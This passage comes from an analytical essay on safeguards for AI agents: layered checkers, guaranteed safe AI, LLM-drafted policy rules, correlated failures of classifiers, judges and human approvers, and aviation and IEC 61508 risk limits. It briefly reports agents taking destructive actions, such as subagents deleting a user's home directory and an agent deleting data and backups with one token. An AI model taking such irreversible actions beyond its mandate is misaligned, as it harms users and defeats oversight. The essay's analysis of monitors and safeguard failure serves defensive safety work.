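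The point about timing is right. If someone approves a deletion on Monday because a second copy exists, the approval is out of date if that copy fails on Tuesday. But a single checker could look up the approval and test the second copy immediately before the deletion. Bensalem and colleagues would classify this checker as several layers with hidden boundaries. That makes their claim nearly impossible to refute, and it then supports checking at several moments more than building separate layers. They do give a practical reason for making the boundaries visible, since auditors can then test each stage by itself.

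Having three stages also suits robots better than databases. The argument assumes that execution can go wrong even when the conditions are suitable. If a database carries out a deletion either completely or not at all, a third stage has little to check. The argument also requires software to determine what the user intends before the agent has observed anything. A user who says "delete the duplicates" hasn't decided which files may be deleted, and someone has to look at the files before deciding.

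Other papers argue for several layers of protection because any one layer can fail. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) points out that an agent protected only by its training has no backup when an attacker defeats that training. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds that filtering actions at run time usually can't make an agent safe if the agent has too much access.

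### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about the world as well as about software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an architecture with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

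For an agent that manages a company's storage, the world model would describe the disks, the copies and how often they fail. The specification might limit the chance of losing any customer record to one in a million per year. The verifier would calculate whether a proposed cleanup stays within that limit.

Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

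Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Predicting the effects of a new virus, for example, might require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Defenders reply that their claim is weaker than the one being criticized. One commenter on Dickson's post notes that the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero.

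Ammann, a coauthor of the proposal, gives the most detailed answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be inexact, but it should be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more (R ⊆ M in the notation above). Such a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann also suggests limiting guarantees to short periods and adding a monitor that switches to a more cautious system if observations contradict the model.

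This works well for the deletion script. The model can assume that the script might delete anything in the folders it can write to. If none of those folders holds the only copy of anything important, the owner can run the script without knowing what it does.

However, the more outcomes a model allows for, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. If an email might lead its reader to do anything, a cautious verifier has to block every email. The approach therefore looks much more promising for actions on disks and permissions than for actions whose harm depends on how people react.

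Since 2024, AI has become much better at proving theorems. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since passed that level. But a better prover does not supply a missing rule or measurement. World models have improved less. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents learned world models that can be formally analyzed as a vision, although it cites work on learning models with a measurable error. In a review of the research, *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

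Existing verified systems for agents, such as LeanGuard, cover only the checker and its rules, not the wider world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but says it is no substitute for working on AI safety.

### Modest rules

The rule "never delete backups" can be written down without defining harm. Someone lists the storage that holds the backups, and the checker rejects every request to delete from it, whatever the agent's reason. This prevents an agent from destroying both the data and its backups.

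Another comment on Dickson's post explains why some rules are much easier to write down than others. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But nobody knows how to write the requirement that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, because that would mean describing everything that could go wrong elsewhere. The theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) is also limited, covering only the effects that the enforcement layer can observe, and the paper does not claim to solve alignment.

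Even this rule takes care to write. "Delete" has to cover the indirect ways of losing a backup described earlier, as well as destroying the key to an encrypted copy. The rule will also block some legitimate work, such as erasing a former customer's data at their request, which is acceptable if such requests are rare enough for a person to handle. The rule doesn't protect files without a backup, so the owner needs another rule for those, perhaps one that requires a copy before any deletion.

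A rule in the harness also keeps working when the agent's instructions drop out of its context. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent started several thousand subagents. Their instructions dropped out of context when they ran out of room, and they deleted the user's home directory.

### Rules written by language models

A large company might need hundreds of modest rules. Writing them by hand takes expertise and time, so researchers have tried using language models to draft them.

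*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) compares two ways of using a model to translate 372 plain-language statements about who may access what into Rego, a policy language. One uses a single prompt. The other is a pipeline that breaks each statement into parts, checks the parts against a list of valid terms, and tests the resulting code.

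| Measure | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that passed every check | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Prohibitions translated correctly | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Ownership conditions included | 40% | 100% |
| Status conditions included | 55.6% | 100% |

The measure in the first row is strict. A rule had to compile, pass a style check and give the right answer in tests of both permitted and forbidden requests, so some rules may have failed only on style. The percentages in the other rows probably come from few cases, since they are consistent with groups as small as eight, five and nine statements.

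The mistakes are still worrying because many produce code that runs normally. With a single prompt, the model sometimes turned a prohibition into code with no active deny rule. It could also turn "the assigned nurse" into "any nurse". In a deletion rule, the same mistake would let every administrator delete a database that only its owner should delete.

Models also write rules that block too much. Yu and colleagues measured this while building NOMOS, the system described earlier that turns a company's policy document into rules. Their model proposed 79 rules for airline tasks and 53 for retail, including many duplicates. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could not have used any tool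 at all. A frontier model made fewer such errors, but six of its 91 proposed rules depended on information that the tool in question does not receive.

Structural checks can't catch a rule that runs but means the wrong thing. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when a request is appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded without it.

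Correcting a rule that lets attacks through can also make it block harmless tasks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, attacks got through in 15 of 105 cases because one rule never took effect. After an automatic repair replaced it with a broader rule, no attacks got through, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. In office tasks with a different agent model, the repaired rules still allowed deletions ordered by an attacker in 1.6% of cases, although the attacker's overall goal failed.

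Other experiments found similar gaps. Yu and colleagues cite a test of model-written AgentSpec rules in household tasks. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. *AIR* (2026) had GPT-5 write rules for detecting incidents and used them without correction. The rules detected more than 80% of incidents in every setting, but some were too closely tied to the examples and others were too abstract to be useful.

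A miss rate of 20% or 30% is too high for irreversible actions, so for now it seems best to treat these rules as drafts. In *ActGov* (2026), a solver checks each proposed set of rules against fixed requirements, and an administrator reviews it before use. For example, the solver can prove that a new rule never permits deleting a backup, but only if someone has already written that requirement correctly.

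### Results that would settle the dispute

A useful test would measure how often rules fail and why. Researchers could collect 300 harmful deletions and several thousand ordinary ones from different companies. Without access to these cases, people and language models would write rules from each company's policies. The researchers would then count the harmful deletions that the rules allowed and the ordinary ones that they blocked. For each mistake, they would record whether the rule lacked context, the checker couldn't analyze a script, or a label was wrong.

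If the rules stopped all 300 harmful deletions and blocked little ordinary work, critics would have to concede that people can write adequate rules for deletion. By the rule of three, the miss rate for similar cases would be below about 1%. If the rules missed some deletions, mostly because of wrong labels, companies could reduce the misses by auditing their records. If most misses came from missing context, better proofs would not help, and a person or an action classifier would have to make those decisions.

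Researchers could test the argument against single-layer enforcement by comparing one checker with three separately certified stages on the same tasks. The single checker would receive both the user's approval and the current state of the data immediately before each action. If both designs missed equally few harmful actions, the main benefit of separate stages would be easier auditing.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI could publish a limit on data loss for a real company's storage, let agents manage that storage for a year, and compare the losses with the limit. They would also have to report how much useful work the verifier allowed. Losses far above the limit would show that the world model was missing something.

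## Do safeguards multiply, and how safe is safe enough?

Rules miss some dangerous actions, classifiers miss others, and backups sometimes fail, so developers often use several safeguards together. The benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same action. Even with a reliable estimate of the combined failure rate, people can disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

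### A risk budget

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one session in 1,000, an action classifier misses 11% of these attempts, and recovery fails 5% of the time. A million sessions would include 1,000 attempts, and the classifier would let 110 of them through. If recovery fails for 5% of those 110, the owner permanently loses something in 5.5 sessions per million.

The last step assumes that recovery works equally well whether or not the classifier misses the action. Without that assumption, the correct formula is

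P(loss) = P(attempt) × P(miss | attempt) × P(recovery fails | attempt and miss),

where the vertical bar means "given". If recovery would fail for 50 of the 1,000 attempts, the classifier might catch all 50 or miss all 50. The same three rates therefore allow anything from 0 to 50 losses per million sessions.

For example, the 50 might be payments that nobody can reverse, while the other 950 are deletions that a backup can restore. If the classifier misses half of the payments and 9% of the deletions, its overall miss rate is still about 11%, but the owner suffers 25 irreversible losses instead of the 5.5 expected if it missed 11% of the payments.

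Independence between safeguards would be extremely valuable if developers could achieve it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that five independent safety techniques, each failing 1% of the time, would all fail together once in 10 billion cases. No one could demonstrate a failure rate nearly that low by testing a single safeguard.

### Overlap between a classifier and a person

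Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows a direct check, because the classifier and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. The counts follow from Anthropic's published figures.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People missed 910 of the 1,053 commands. They blocked 13.6% overall, but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed. If people and the classifier had failed independently, both would have missed about 910 × 116 / 1,053 = 100 commands, but both missed 110. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 cases were independent of one another, but the evidence is weaker if the testers saw only a few different commands.

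The ten extra misses put the result about 60% of the way from independence to complete overlap, which would have produced 116 misses in total. Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with 9.5% under independence. The improvement is small mainly because the testers blocked so little.

### Overlap between rules and language models

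*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested four language model judges and a checker on 560 dangerous actions. The checker uses 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The table shows two of the pairs.

| Pair | Miss rates separately | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

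The rules and the judge failed together about as often as independence predicts, while the two judges did so almost five times as often. To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The rules and the judge count as about 2.1.

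A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Of the possible three-judge groups, three missed 19 to 25 actions each, counting requests for human review as misses. The rules caught 17 to 22 of each group's misses, but a fourth judge caught at most 6. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule checker's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed.

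The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on some of the actions and patched them after seeing others. On 87 dangerous actions from an unfamiliar source, the rules missed 52.9% and overlapped more with the judges. Nobody adapted attacks to the safeguards, so the result may not hold against an attacker.

Other research also finds that language models share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain expected if their errors were independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so replacing both judges with better ones could reduce each judge's miss rate more than the rate at which both miss together.

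### Why safeguards fail together

Some actions are harder to judge than others. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges to this shared difficulty, depending on the measure, but the data do not show what causes the rest. Similar training could contribute. Two judges can also lack the same information, as when neither can see which files `make clean` will delete.

Different kinds of safeguards can still depend on the same setting or password. In the July deletions, users had turned off both the sandbox and the automatic review. At PocketOS, the agent could use a single token to delete the data and make the backups unavailable.

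According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a layer of protection in an industrial system is independent only if someone can demonstrate that no common cause could make it fail along with another layer. A backup that the agent can delete would not meet this test.

| Pair | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Two language model judges | Similar training, or the same missing information |
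| Classifier and human approver | A command whose text does not show its effects |
| Classifier and sandbox | A setting that disables both, or damage inside the permitted folder |
| Classifier and backup | A password that gives access to both the data and the backup |

A classifier and a sandbox should have fewer failures in common than two classifiers would. The classifier has to infer what the user wants, while the operating system enforcing the sandbox only checks whether a command may write to a particular location. A misleading message can fool the classifier without affecting the sandbox. But neither would necessarily protect files inside the project folder, where Claude Code's auto mode allows edits without review and a typical sandbox allows writing.

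Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who loosens the sandbox to finish a task may remove the layer the budget relies on. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

A developer can measure the combined failure rate without answering that question in general. In a copy of the real system, testers would stage varied dangerous actions, send them through every safeguard, and try to recover from those that got through. If about 550 independent attempts caused no permanent loss, the developer could be 95% confident that the combined failure rate was below 0.55%. This equals the product of the 11% and 5% in the budget, but the test also accounts for any overlap between the safeguards' failures.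 The testers should also record what each safeguard would have done after another had blocked the action, to show which pairs tend to miss the same actions.

### As safe as the person it replaces

Under a relative standard, an automatic safeguard is good enough if it does at least as well as the person who would otherwise do the job. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts".

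The best argument for this standard is that users have to choose between the options that exist. If a company kept permission prompts until it had a nearly perfect classifier, users would keep approving dangerous commands. The standard is also fairly easy to test. A thousand commands were enough to show a large difference between the testers and the classifier, but not enough to show that either had a very low error rate.

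The main objection is that the average user is a low standard. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so a classifier could do better and still miss far too many for a production database. A careful database administrator is a more relevant comparison for that work.

A safeguard that misses a smaller share of dangerous actions can still allow more losses in total if agents attempt more of them. The testers missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, so switching to the classifier reduces the number of missed actions unless dangerous attempts become about 7.8 times as common. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts grow in proportion, that increase is far below the threshold. But a user who once approved every step of a single agent might now leave ten running overnight. With ten times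 as many dangerous attempts, about 27% more would get through than before.

The relative standard also does not account for how failures cluster. A fault in a widely used classifier can affect all its users at once. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several plans, which makes shared faults more important.

### Absolute limits in aviation and industry

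An absolute standard limits the risk regardless of how well people did the job before. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), sets stricter limits for failures that would do more harm.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
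| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure of one in a billion comes from the Concorde program. British regulators wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They assumed at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of that limit.

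The FAA does not consider the number sufficient. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A company that applied this rule to its databases would have to reject a design like PocketOS's, however rarely the agent misused its token.

Under the same guidance, manufacturers that rely on the crew to respond to a warning should verify that the crew will recognize it. By that reasoning, a permission prompt is a weak safeguard if only 14% of people refuse the dangerous command it shows.

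Other industries use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains its four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits are:

| Safety integrity level | Share of demands on which the function may fail |
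|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous actions would fall just short of the lowest level. For functions that must act more often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

Engineers choose a level based on the risk they can tolerate. They multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each layer, as in the agent's risk budget, and add protection if the result is too high. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank with the existing layers would reach dangerous pressure once in 833 years, but the limit is once in 10,000 years. Adding an independent function that fails 5% of the time reduces the frequency to about once in 16,700 years.

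A company can do the same for its agents. With 100,000 sessions a year, it would expect 0.55 permanent losses a year under the original budget, or about one every two years. To reduce that to one per century, it would need another independent safeguard that fails less than 2% of the time.

The best argument for an absolute limit is that when an agent loses customers' records, it doesn't help those customers that a person might have lost the records sooner. Another advantage is that a company can set one limit for all its agents together, so the allowed failure rate per action falls as they do more work. With a limit per action or per flight hour, the expected number of failures still grows with use.

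The main objection is that testing often can't show that a system meets a very low limit, so insisting on the limit could keep a less safe human process in place. Aviation partly avoids this problem by requiring careful design and development as well as tests, but a language model has no complete specification to check its behavior against.

The two standards can be combined. Lundteigen describes the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, under which some risks are always unacceptable and others are low enough to need no further reduction. Between these limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For agents, a company could set an absolute ceiling on permanent losses, then choose among the systems that stay below it by comparing them with people.

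### Standards for AI in safety systems

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still current in July 2026, and Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI in the safety functions it covers. Training data give only an implicit specification, and engineers cannot review a trained model's behavior the way they review conventional code. A company that follows this edition therefore could not use a language model classifier as a certified safety function, even if the classifier missed far fewer than 11% of dangerous actions.

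Standards bodies are working on ways to include AI in functional safety standards. The comment period for a draft of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on April 11, 2026. The proposal for a companion part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. A sandbox around an agent follows the second approach and avoids having to certify the model itself. These documents concern safety systems in general, so they do not set a permitted rate of deleted files or mistaken payments.

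### Evidence for three actions

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. The FAA similarly expects only a basic assessment of failures with no effect on safety, but usually a detailed analysis of hazardous and catastrophic ones. The table applies this idea to three actions.

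| Action | Evidence for the relative standard | Evidence for an absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | The agent makes no more cleanup mistakes than the user | The command cannot reach anything outside the scratch folder |
| Drop a production table | The safeguards catch at least as many wrong requests as a database administrator | Tests of the whole system, including restoration, support a limit on permanent losses |
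| Send a large payment | The safeguards catch at least as many errors and frauds as finance staff | A cap limits the loss, and tests with adaptive attackers support a limit on wrong payments |

For the scratch file, the absolute standard may be the easier to meet. If the file is disposable, even frequent mistakes do almost no harm. The developer mainly has to show that the command won't delete something else, as the cleanup commands did in July.

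Suppose agents attempt one wrong deletion of the production table a year and the company accepts one permanent loss per century. The safeguards together may then fail in at most 1% of attempts. About 300 staged deletions without a permanent loss would support this limit with 95% confidence.

If the company could assume that its checker and its backups fail independently, each could have a failure rate of up to 10%. About 30 tests of each without a failure would give at least 90% confidence that both are within that limit, so the company would need 60 tests in total instead of 300. But it would have to justify the assumption, for example by showing that the agent has no access to the backups and that one faulty label could not mislead both systems.

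To test the automatic safeguards against the relative standard, the company could give them and administrators the same staged requests during ordinary work. If administrators missed 5% and the safeguards missed 2%, about 590 requests for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would show that the safeguards were better, but not that a 2% miss rate was low enough.

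The payment needs stronger evidence because we can't include recovery in the budget. Without recovery, the original rates give 110 losses per million sessions instead of 5.5. A second approver who catches 95% of the wrong payments that the classifier misses would reduce losses to 5.5 again. An approver who catches 95% of all wrong payments might catch a much smaller share of the ones the classifier misses, since a convincing fake invoice could get past both. Comparing the invoice with a separate record of what the company ordered would help if the attacker can't change that record.

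A spending cap that the agent can't change can be better evidence of safety than a low measured failure rate. Payments above the cap would need a separate process. The acceptable cap depends on the company, since a loss that barely affects a bank could bankrupt a small firm.

### Data on total losses

To compare the standards in practice, companies would have to record the number of actions, the amount of useful work, and permanent losses by severity, before and after adopting agents. They would also have to give agents to randomly chosen teams first, because teams that volunteer may differ from the others.

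If total losses fell while the amount of work rose, the agents would pass the relative test by any of these measures. Supporters of absolute limits could then check whether the remaining losses were below their ceiling. If losses per action fell but total losses rose, the result would depend on which standard was used. More data could show how large the extra losses were and who suffered them, but people would still have to decide whether the extra work justified those losses.
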